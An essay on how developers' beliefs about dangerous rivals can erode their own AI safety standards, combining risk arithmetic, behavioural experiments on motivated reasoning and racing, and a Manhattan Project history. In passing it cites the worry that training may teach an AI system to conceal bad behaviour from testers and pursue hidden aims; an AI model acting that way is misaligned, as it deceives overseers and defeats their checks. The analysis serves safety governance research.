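# How the belief that rivals are more dangerous erodes a developer's own safety standards

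## The argument that rivals are more dangerous, and when it holds

People who build dangerous technology often argue that they must accept more risk than they would like, because otherwise someone less careful will build it first. Weapons scientists and military planners made this argument in the twentieth century. In the past decade it has become common among frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI systems are among the most capable of their time. Some of these companies say that a badly built system could cause a catastrophe, but they keep building partly because they expect others to build worse systems.

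A developer needs two more months to finish safety tests on a new system, but a rival is about to release something similar, and the rival's testing looks thin from the outside. The developer can finish its tests and let the rival go first, or cut them short and release now. If the rival is as careless as it looks, releasing now might be safer for the world. It is also more profitable, which leaves the decision open to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants.

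A developer's safety standard is the level of protection it says it must reach before it trains, uses or releases a system. Safeguards are measures that make a system less likely to cause harm, such as limits on its use or security for its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere). Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities require which safeguards. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes wide differences in how they define risk levels, how often they call for tests, and how much they commit the company to do if a test result is bad.

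Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established risk management, which usually sets limits using an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. A description leaves more room for interpretation than a number does, which matters most when a new system comes close to the threshold. A developer may then create a moving threshold by redefining its standard, usually in small steps, just as the standard is about to become burdensome. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its own standards because of what rivals do.

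### Careful developers and careless ones

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI developer Anthropic, described the developer's dilemma in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He divides developers into the cautious and the incautious by how seriously they take the danger that an AI system ends up with aims its makers never intended. All of them want to be ahead, but any developer that races may build such a system, and one is enough to endanger them all.

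Karnofsky does not conclude that cautious developers should stay out, since the most powerful systems would then probably belong to incautious ones. He hopes that cautious developers together remain strong enough to stop the others from releasing dangerous systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. A careful developer might therefore want a powerful system early. Suppose the system were verified safe, meaning that its safety rested on evidence strong enough to rely on and not merely on the developer's word. The developer could then use it to find and repair security holes before attackers reached them, watch for dangerous projects elsewhere, or speed up safety research and share the results freely, including with rivals.

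This argument holds only if the developer has verified that its system is safe. If it puts a system with hidden aims in charge of defending the world's computers, it causes the accident it meant to prevent. Verification is also slow. Karnofsky points out that making a system safe enough to sell may take far less effort than making it robustly safe, because training can remove the bad behaviour that testers see while teaching the system to conceal the rest. A developer in a hurry is therefore strongly tempted to treat its product's good behaviour as proof of safety.

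Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, describes the same pressure from inside a company. *The Checklist* (2024) gives his personal view of what a developer like Anthropic has to get right. He thinks staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority in the current stage, because safety work needs access to frontier technology. This priority is subject to safety constraints that may turn out to be very demanding. In the next stage, AI systems would do much of the safety research themselves, so researchers would be relying on systems whose safety they had only recently argued for.

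Bowman writes that a framework that is much too lax leaves unacceptable risk, while one that is much too strict may force a clearly unwarranted pause, which would do great harm and bring no real benefit. To check how well a framework is written, he proposes the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who doubts this family of dangers. The test is to imagine that another developer adopts the framework as binding policy and puts a thorough sceptic in charge of it. A good framework should still make that developer behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see. A rule seems very unlikely to pass if its strictness depends on how dangerous the person applying it thinks competitors are.

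*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, argues that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment (how to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough in time, and even less likely to know it if they do. Competition and thin regulation mean that developers cannot count on being able to wait. The essay proposes building many partly independent checks and retraining whenever one of them turns up a warning sign. It says that looking harder into a warning sign is prudent if there are reasonable assurances that others are not already taking much greater risks. That position is defensible, but it also means that a developer's belief about rivals helps to decide how much checking it does before it calls a system verified.

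### Marginal risk and its baselines

When developers compare themselves with rivals, they usually talk about marginal risk, which is the risk an action adds to what would exist anyway, given what others do. Absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the marginal approach generally sensible, partly because absolute risk is so hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare. For example, researchers testing whether a chatbot helps people make weapons should compare it with internet search, which a would-be attacker already has. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

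The phrase "what would exist anyway" is ambiguous. A developer can compare its new model with unaided people, the technology of 2023, its own last model, or the most dangerous model anyone else has on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines that exclude modern AI from those that include it, and reports that developers are inconsistent in specifying which they use.

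The choice of baseline makes a large difference over time. Suppose each new release is a tenth more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten such releases the newest system is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a slippery slope when developers apply it to models whose weights anyone can download.

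Other industries also use marginal risk. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI is unusual in using rivals as the baseline. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. Yet by October 2025 they counted at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks whose documents referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, either openly or by implication.

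### "Our addition is small"

People confuse two arguments about dangerous rivals. One, the added-risk argument, is that a rival has already put the world in danger, so any risk a developer adds by relaxing its own standard is small by comparison.

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *h* be the chance that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe, and *r* the chance that the rival's does. If the two hazards are independent, the world comes through only when both systems turn out safe, so

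total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

If a rival has *r* = 10% and the relaxed standard raises *h* from 2% to 4%, the total goes from 11.8% to 13.6%. The developer has added 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 2 points it would have added with no rival. These figures, and those in the examples below, are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

This is because the increase equals the rise in *h* multiplied by (1 − *r*). The developer's extra hazard counts in full except in cases where the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway. When *r* is 10%, those cases reduce a two-point rise by only a tenth, to 1.8 points. At *r* = 50% the increase is one point, and at *r* = 90% it is 0.2 points. Two points may well be small compared with the rival's ten, but they still add to the total risk.

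A reader of the blog post *marginal risk is bs* replied with a case where an additional developer adds little risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone. Any developer that builds one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first system built determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers, so the third adds less than three points. The example is correct, and the post's author accepted it as a correction to the rougher sum in the post. But the third developer adds little only because catastrophe is already very likely with two. As the author replied, the rough sum is more accurate when the risks are smaller.

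Every developer can also make this argument at the same time. Three developers with hazards of 2% each create a total risk of 5.9%. If each moves to 4%, reasoning that its own addition is minor, the total reaches 11.5%. Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy for harms with several sufficient causes. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each owner can point out that precautions at its own mine would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold them all liable.

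Independence is a simplification, and dropping it can lower or raise the total risk. Developers use similar methods, so one unknown fact about those methods may make all their systems dangerous or none of them. In the extreme case, where the developer's system fails only if the rival's fails too, the total stays at 10% whether *h* is 2% or 4%, and the added-risk argument holds. But a developer that believed this should value its unfinished tests more, because they would also be evidence about the rival's system. Conversely, Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might swap code or amplify one another's behaviour, which would make the total worse than the formula gives.

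The one important exception concerns misuse. Suppose someone asks the developer's system for help with a weapon, the system refuses, and the person gets the help from the rival's system instead. The refusal has then prevented nothing. If every refused misuser did this, dropping the safeguard would add no risk, even with a modest *r*, because the same people would do the same harm with the rival's help.

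Williams and colleagues describe three conditions that must hold for a rival's more dangerous system to make a developer's safeguards pointless. The misuser must know that the rival's system can help. Switching must be easy, which it may not be if the alternative is a downloadable model that needs special hardware and some skill to run. And the two systems must be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths that a misuser could combine. They also note that a misuser may pick the best-known model over the most dangerous one, so a famous developer cannot assume that an obscure rival's weak safeguards have made its own pointless.

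The exception applies mostly to misuse, where someone refused by one system can switch to another. If two careless chatbots give harmful medical advice, each harms some of its own users, and the total harm grows with the number of people exposed. A refusal by one system also doesn't cause another to escape its developer's control. A developer relying on the exception should be able to say what kind of misuser it has in mind and why that person would switch.

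### "It is safer that we arrive first"

The arrive-first argument is stronger. The developer admits that relaxing its standard adds danger, but claims the added danger is worth accepting because a more dangerous rival would otherwise be more likely to arrive first.

Assume that whoever arrives first with a sufficiently powerful system settles the outcome. If that system is safe, it protects the world from the loser's system, and if it is not, catastrophe follows. Let *w* be the developer's chance of being first. Then

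total risk = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*r*.

The total risk is the developer's hazard, *h*, multiplied by its chance of winning, *w*, plus the rival's hazard, *r*, multiplied by the developer's chance of losing. Suppose that lowering the developer's safety standard raises *h* from 2% to 4%, as before, and that the time saved raises *w* from 50% to 60%. The total is 1% + 0.5*r* with the old standard and 2.4% + 0.4*r* with the lowered one. Lowering the standard therefore adds 1.4 percentage points and subtracts a tenth of *r*, so it reduces the total risk only if *r* is above 14%.

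| Rival's hazard *r* | Total risk, standard kept | Total risk, standard lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 14% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 10.4% |

If the rival's hazard is truly 10%, a developer that lowers its bar raises the risk from 6.0% to 6.4%. But a developer that believes the hazard is 20% will calculate that the same change cuts the risk from 11.0% to 10.4%, and may lower its bar in good conscience.

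It may seem odd that a rival with a hazard of 10%, five times the developer's original figure, is not dangerous enough to justify the change. The general break-even explains it:

break-even *r* = new *h* + (old *w* × rise in *h*) ÷ (rise in *w*).

In the example this is 4% + (50% × 2%) ÷ 10%, or 14%. The rival has to be more dangerous than the developer would be under its lowered standard, by enough to offset the added risk in the cases the developer would have won anyway. Those are half of all cases here, while lowering the standard changes the winner in only a tenth.

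The break-even is sensitive to how much the shortcut raises *w*. If *w* rises only to 55%, the rival's hazard must exceed 24% before relaxing the standard makes sense. If *w* rises to 70%, the rival's hazard need only exceed 9%. The break-even also depends on the developer's own hazard, and rises from 14% to 26% if *h* under the relaxed standard is really 6% and not 4%. The safety tests the developer is proposing to skip would have helped to estimate *h*.

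The formula also assumes that a safe winner can protect everyone else, which requires Karnofsky's containment. If the winner's system is safe but cannot stop the rival's from being released later or from doing damage, both hazards remain and the total follows the formula for two independent hazards. In that case, arriving first does not reduce the risk, and the shortcut raises it from 11.8% to 13.6%. A developer therefore cannot use both the added-risk argument and the arrive-first argument for the same release, because the first depends on the rival's danger being there regardless, while the second depends on winning to remove it.

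The arrive-first argument can still be sound. On these numbers, lowering the safety bar is the right decision if the rival's risk, *r*, is 20%, doing so really improves the developer's odds of being first, and its system can protect others once it arrives. A developer that refused on principle would then leave the world worse off. But the decision depends on *r*, the input the developer is least able to measure and most tempted to inflate.

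Measuring how dangerous a rival's system is would mean assessing both what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that developers keep some safeguards confidential, and that watching a model's behaviour from outside does not reveal all of them. Public claims about capability may also be incomplete or exaggerated. Developers appear to lack rigorous ways of judging how well their own safeguards work, so it is doubtful that they could judge a rival's. Williams and colleagues expect developers to overrate their own measures and underrate those of competitors, and they expect commercial pressure to strengthen this bias. Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to careful developers racing, concedes in a footnote that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems are the safer ones and that it should therefore go ahead.

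The same uncertainty affects the argument when the rivals are states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine the American version, that the United States must reach general AI before China does. They think that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, much of the case for hurrying rests on a misjudgement of its intentions.

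Mistakes of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. Karnofsky's essay describes two companies that would each love to go slowly but worry that the other will not. Suppose each has a true hazard of 2%, an even chance of being first, and a mistaken belief that the other's hazard is 20%. Using the sum above, each estimates that lowering its bar would reduce total risk from 11.0% to 10.4%, so each lowers it. Both speed up, so neither gains a lead, but the true risk doubles from 2% to 4%. Each company can now point to a rival that really has cut its tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that if companies count rivals' expected systems when setting a limit on risk, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

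The pair of companies may not describe the industry well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, rejected the view that all developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If some rivals want to go fast whatever anyone else does, a careful developer's restraint will not slow them down, and the argument for arriving first gains some force. In recent economic models of AI races, restraint by a single developer also has only a limited benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a prize while each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the paper's illustrative numbers, three racing developers cross the most dangerous stretch in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than the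 rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

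## Experiments on convenient beliefs about others and on slipping standards

A developer that wants to release early has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because if they seem dangerous enough, taking a shortcut looks responsible. But an incentive to believe something doesn't guarantee that anyone will believe it. Psychologists and economists have tested for decades whether people come to believe what suits them, often using students and small sums of money, and the results are more mixed than everyday talk about self-deception suggests.

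### Motivated reasoning and its limits

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. People sometimes want the right answer, whatever it is, and sometimes want a particular one. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be reasonable. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough to support it. Their search is biased because they recall the memories and apply the rules of inference that favour that conclusion. They don't notice this bias, so the result feels objective to them.

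In one of Kunda's own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, to whom the claimed risk did not apply, showed no such difference.

In another experiment, Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso led students to think that either extraversion or introversion helped people succeed academically. Those led to favor introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than the others did. But most of them had been extraverts to begin with, and they still placed themselves on the extraverted side of the scale, because what they already knew about themselves limited how far their views of themselves could shift.

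*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia, 2010) connects this limit to work by Christopher Hsee, who found that considerations people could not defend influenced their decisions more when the legitimate ones were vague. A rival's safety is a very vague consideration. A developer would struggle to convince itself that a rival had skipped its tests if the rival had published them in full, but it can believe many things about tests that no outsider has seen.

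In many experiments of this type, people who want different conclusions often also know different things, so they may read the same evidence differently without any bias. For example, a woman who has drunk coffee for twenty years without ill effects has some evidence about its safety. The cleanest solution is to randomly assign who has a reason to want a particular conclusion.

### The corruption game

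Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) used what they call a corruption game in *Conveniently Upset*. The 2010 working paper of the same title describes the first version, which 64 students played at a private university in Argentina.

Each student first earned 10 tokens by finding number sequences on a screen. The experimenters then paired the students anonymously and made one student in each pair the allocator and the other the seller. The allocator decided how to divide the pair's 20 tokens. At the same time, and without knowing the division, the seller chose the price at which the experimenters would buy all the tokens. The seller could accept 2 pesos per token, or 1 peso per token plus a side payment of 10 pesos that went to the seller alone. Taking the side payment was the corrupt choice, although the instructions never used that word.

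With an even split, a seller earned 20 pesos either way, so the corrupt choice only reduced the allocator's earnings by 10. A seller with only 4 tokens would earn 8 pesos by being honest and 14 by being corrupt. So a seller who expected a greedy allocator had a good reason to be corrupt, and an allocator who expected a corrupt seller could feel entitled to be greedy.

Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens, and the rest could take at most two. Neither group of allocators knew about the other, and sellers did not know either limit, so allocators could not infer anything about sellers' behavior from their own limit. If the two groups held different beliefs about sellers, a likely cause was that one group had more to gain from thinking badly of them.

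Allocators who could take eight tokens took six on average, while the others took 1.5. Those who could take eight were also 40 percentage points more likely to say that their own partner had been corrupt. Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia also asked what share of all the sellers in the room had taken the side payment, and paid 5 pesos for a correct answer. The gap on this question was 20 percentage points, though with about thirty allocators it was only marginally significant (p = 0.078).

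This is weaker support than it looks for the suspicion that people think worse of others when it pays. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) reports that, in the original data, allocators who could take a lot were nearly right about how many sellers were corrupt, while those who could take little underestimated the number. The first group estimated that 69% of sellers were corrupt and the second estimated 49%, when the true figure was 75%. In a second version of the game, with different prices, the estimates were 64% and 48%, and the true figure was 66%.

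Ging-Jehli and colleagues therefore distinguish relative cynicism, thinking worse of others than people without the temptation do, from absolute cynicism, thinking worse of others than they deserve. They find only the relative form in the original data. They suggest that people generally like to believe the person they are dealing with is decent, and that a temptation to take money reduces this goodwill.

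Di Tella and colleagues had used a different benchmark. In an extra treatment, they forced allocators to take a fixed amount, so the allocators had no need for an excuse. These allocators estimated corruption at 56%. If that is what an unbiased person believes, the tempted allocators in the second version overestimated corruption by 8 percentage points. Ging-Jehli and colleagues reply that this treatment had only about 15 usable observations, and that removing the allocator's choice changes the game. Their case seems stronger, since sellers' actual behavior is the more natural test of a belief about sellers. They also mention an explanation that doesn't involve excuses. People find it hard to ignore what they privately know, so an allocator who could take eight tokens may have imagined that sellers expected this and protected themselves.

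Attempts to repeat the game have had mixed results. Ging-Jehli and colleagues ran it in Switzerland with a substantially larger sample and found the relative gap again, but the tempted allocators were no more cynical than neutral observers. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, report that they broadly replicated the core finding, with a smaller effect and some failures on secondary measures. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, found the reverse in an experiment with 118 people in Cologne. There, 57% of the allocators who could take a lot thought their partner was corrupt, compared with 86% of those who could take little. In fact, 80% of sellers were corrupt. Verrina had told allocators about their limit from the start and used more neutral wording, and either change might have affected the result. An effect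 that can disappear or reverse under changes this small is a weak basis for predictions about companies.

There is better evidence for a simpler way of making excuses, which is to avoid information. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, people could find out for free how their decision would affect someone else. Many chose not to, and then behaved more selfishly. Ahumada and colleagues fully replicated this result. A developer could similarly never ask a rival what tests it had run, and would not need to hold any false belief to do so.

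The corruption game also makes it harder to accuse a company of bias, because a company with an interest in distrusting its rivals may see them more accurately than a company without one. Its belief about a rival can be convenient, and less favorable than other people's, and still be correct. Showing that the belief is wrong requires evidence about the rival, or at least the judgement of someone with nothing to gain.

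### Taking before the other side can

Ging-Jehli and colleagues also designed a game that more closely resembles the argument for arriving first. Two players start with 10 chips each, worth 2 Swiss francs apiece. Ann moves first and can take any even number of Bob's chips. Bob can then take chips from Ann, but he must spend half a chip for each chip he takes. If Ann has taken all his chips, Bob has nothing to spend and can't take any of hers. Ann should therefore take everything if she truly fears Bob, but she can also tell herself that she fears him when she merely wants his money.

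Eighty people played each role, and another eighty watched as neutral observers and guessed what the players would do. The Anns took 8 chips on average, and 50 of the 80 took all ten. Those who took everything expected Bob to take 8.2 chips if they left him alone, while the others expected 4.2. Either a self-serving bias or honest fear would produce this pattern.

The observers help separate the two. On average, the Anns expected an unprovoked Bob to take 6.7 chips, the observers expected 6.3, and the Bobs actually took 5.6. The differences were not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could easily miss a bias of half a chip. So the people who struck first were, as a group, about as realistic as people with no reason to strike.

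When Ann took chips first, Bob also took more. He took 5.6 of the 10 chips available to him when she took nothing, and 8.5 of 12 when she took two. A first mover who took a few chips and left Bob able to respond would have made him greedier, and could have mistaken his greed for proof that she had been right about him.

People do not accept every excuse, either. Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite work by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, who found that participants did not use the reasoning "if I don't do it, someone else will" where a strong social norm forbade the act. Whether AI developers would also reject this excuse presumably depends on whether safety testing is a strong social norm among them or only a habit.

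### Racing against a rival who has already cut corners

Allocators in the corruption game had to guess what the other person had done, but developers sometimes know because a rival's shortcut is public. A developer responding to a known shortcut doesn't need a distorted belief about the rival, so studying that response requires a different kind of experiment.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The main analysis included the 338 who remained after exclusions and dropouts. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each participant played a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy".

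In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, worth 2 pence. If both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or £2, and tied players shared it.

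At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

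The payoffs imply the following expected earnings for a player in a nine-round race where both sides stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe against Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| Safe against Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |

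When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose Safe. Yet against a rival who was certain to play Unsafe, playing Unsafe still paid slightly better than playing Safe. Mixed play was more tempting still, because one Unsafe round in an otherwise Safe race won the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it.

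Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that people's taste for gambling would influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The experimenters later added the 10% group, where players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it weakens in analyses that account for other factors and for the much larger share of South Africans in the later group. One caption in the preprint also gives the difference in the opposite direction from the table of averages.

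The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players tended to copy their opponent's last move. An Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4 in a simpler regression, and by about 1.8 in the fullest one for a player who had just played Safe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, this raises the chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to roughly 65–70%.

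The model that Fernández Domingos and Han specified in advance gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, and its estimate of the multiplier is about 1.3, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect how reckless a pair was overall more than a response to the latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figures as the causal effect of one round on the next.

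The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, though this association was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

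If the opponent effect is real, it supports part of what developers say about competition. People who watch a rival cut corners do seem to cut more corners themselves, even without a taste for risk or a false belief. But a developer that is right about its rival may still be unwise to match it. The break-even calculation for arriving first also depends on how much the shortcut improves the developer's chances and how much danger it adds. And the players in this race gambled only with their own winnings, while a developer that cuts its tests gambles partly with other people's safety, which might make it more careful than these players or less so.

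### Inspection stations and their customers

A large field study found that competition lowered a safety standard. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Private garages carry out these tests, and fee caps leave them little room to compete on price. They can compete by being lenient, which is illegal but appeals to drivers whose cars pollute too much.

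Bennett and colleagues found that inspection stations with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. These stations were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, which suggests that they passed more cars to keep customers. In earlier research on California inspections, Thomas Hubbard also found that drivers were more likely to return to a station that had passed them. Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors at random, so differences between neighbourhoods may explain some of the pattern, but the lost customers make competition a plausible cause.

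A station owner only has to notice that strictness costs money for standards to slip, even if the owner doesn't think ill of the garage across the road. Similarly, an AI developer that weakens a safeguard mainly because it is losing customers to a more permissive rival may say it did so because the rival is dangerous. The analogy is limited because drivers actively want a lenient test, while a developer's customers may not know or care how it tested a model for catastrophic risks.

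### How a standard moves

The experiments so far concern a single decision, or a short series of decisions under fixed rules. A threshold moves more slowly, as people keep using the same word for a danger but gradually change what they mean by it.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. At first about half the dots came from the blue end. When the experimenters made blue dots rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people began to judge milder ones as threatening or unethical.

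Levari and colleagues also ran the colour task in reverse, and people's idea of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. If judgements of danger behave in the same way, people grow stricter as problems become rarer, but a team that sees alarming test results in every new model may come to regard the milder ones as normal, without wanting to or noticing. This would affect a threshold described in words more than a numerical one.

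The colour result does not carry over to every judgement. In a later paper, *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2022), Levari traced it to people judging things against the range and frequency of what they have recently seen, and found conditions in which it disappeared. Also, unlike the participants, who could not look back at earlier dots, safety staff can reread last year's report.

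Small steps might also make it easier for people to do something they recognise as wrong. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues gave people several rounds of tasks in which they could claim more money than they had earned. People cheated more in the final round when the reward for cheating had grown gradually than when the large reward appeared all at once. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, the habit of finding reasons why an act isn't really wrong, because someone who has excused a small lie can use the same excuse for a slightly larger one.

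Other experimenters have found the opposite. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments with a bribery game and kept the size of the payoffs constant. People were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first gone through minor forms of it. This may be because a single bad act is easier to excuse than a series. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say which better describes a company revising its rules, so the slippery slope is not an established law of behaviour. A run of small changes to a safety framework is a reason to look at the total change, but it doesn't prove that each step made the next one easier.

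### From small stakes to executives

These experiments are far removed from decisions at a frontier AI developer. The Argentine students could earn about enough for three lunches in the university cafeteria, and the online racers competed for £2. Executives deciding whether to delay a release may have billions of dollars and their own reputations at stake. Larger stakes give them more reason both to believe what suits them and to be right, and they can pay people to find out what is true.

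Experience and real money do not reliably remove the bias. Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia cite a study by Linda Babcock and colleagues of teacher contract negotiators in the United States, who chose which other school districts counted as comparable in ways that favoured their own side. The bias was associated with more strikes. A developer makes a similar choice when it picks the baseline for marginal risk, and that choice can decide the result. However, a survey of Mormons, who owe a tenth of their income to their church, found little sign that they defined "income" to suit themselves.

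Companies also decide in groups, whereas nearly everyone in these experiments decided alone. Colleagues can point out that the evidence about a rival is thin, but they can also supply justifications. Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, found that people lied more for money after talking it over in a group than they had alone. Group members produced more arguments for lying than for honesty, and the discussion changed how widely they thought others shared the norm of honesty. The people making a decision at an AI company may also all draw a salary from it, own a stake in it and believe that its competitors are worse, and they may have months to find a justification they can all accept.

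## The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone, 1944–1945

The United States built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, their leaders had good evidence that Germany was far from building one. The work continued, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped the bombs on Japan, a country that the scientists had never expected to build its own.

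### How the fear of a German bomb grew and faded

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and the country still had some of the world's best physicists. *Alsos Mission* (2014), a history by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi as extremely worried, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. In August 1939 Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of atomic bombs.

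Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began experiments towards a bomb late that year. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in the 1990s, he says he believed scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction, but that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Rotblat wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, a reason that depended on there being a German bomb to deter.

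American fear peaked in mid-1942, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own, which was prudent but also helped his case for speeding up the American programme. Wellerstein thinks the fear was both genuine and self-serving. It was also roughly accurate until then, since the two countries had been in similar positions. But just as the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans judged that it would take more resources than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed.

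By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, was less sure. In January 1944 he wrote to the British field marshal John Dill, agreeing that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he pointed to repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and to its scientists' early interest in the problem. He wanted this evidence explained away before the Allies disregarded the danger.

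Groves had a case, because intelligence officers who see no bomb factory may have missed it, and a mistake could have led to the destruction of London. But his rule put the whole burden of proof on those who doubted the threat. Compton had needed no evidence about Germany to raise the alarm, while Groves wanted every doubt removed before anyone lowered it. This can be sensible caution, but it also suits motivated reasoning, because a person can keep a useful belief without asserting anything false. Wellerstein judges that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since even a remote chance of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

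Other leaders relaxed about the German threat sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that the country *had been* in a serious race early on. By then he was using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

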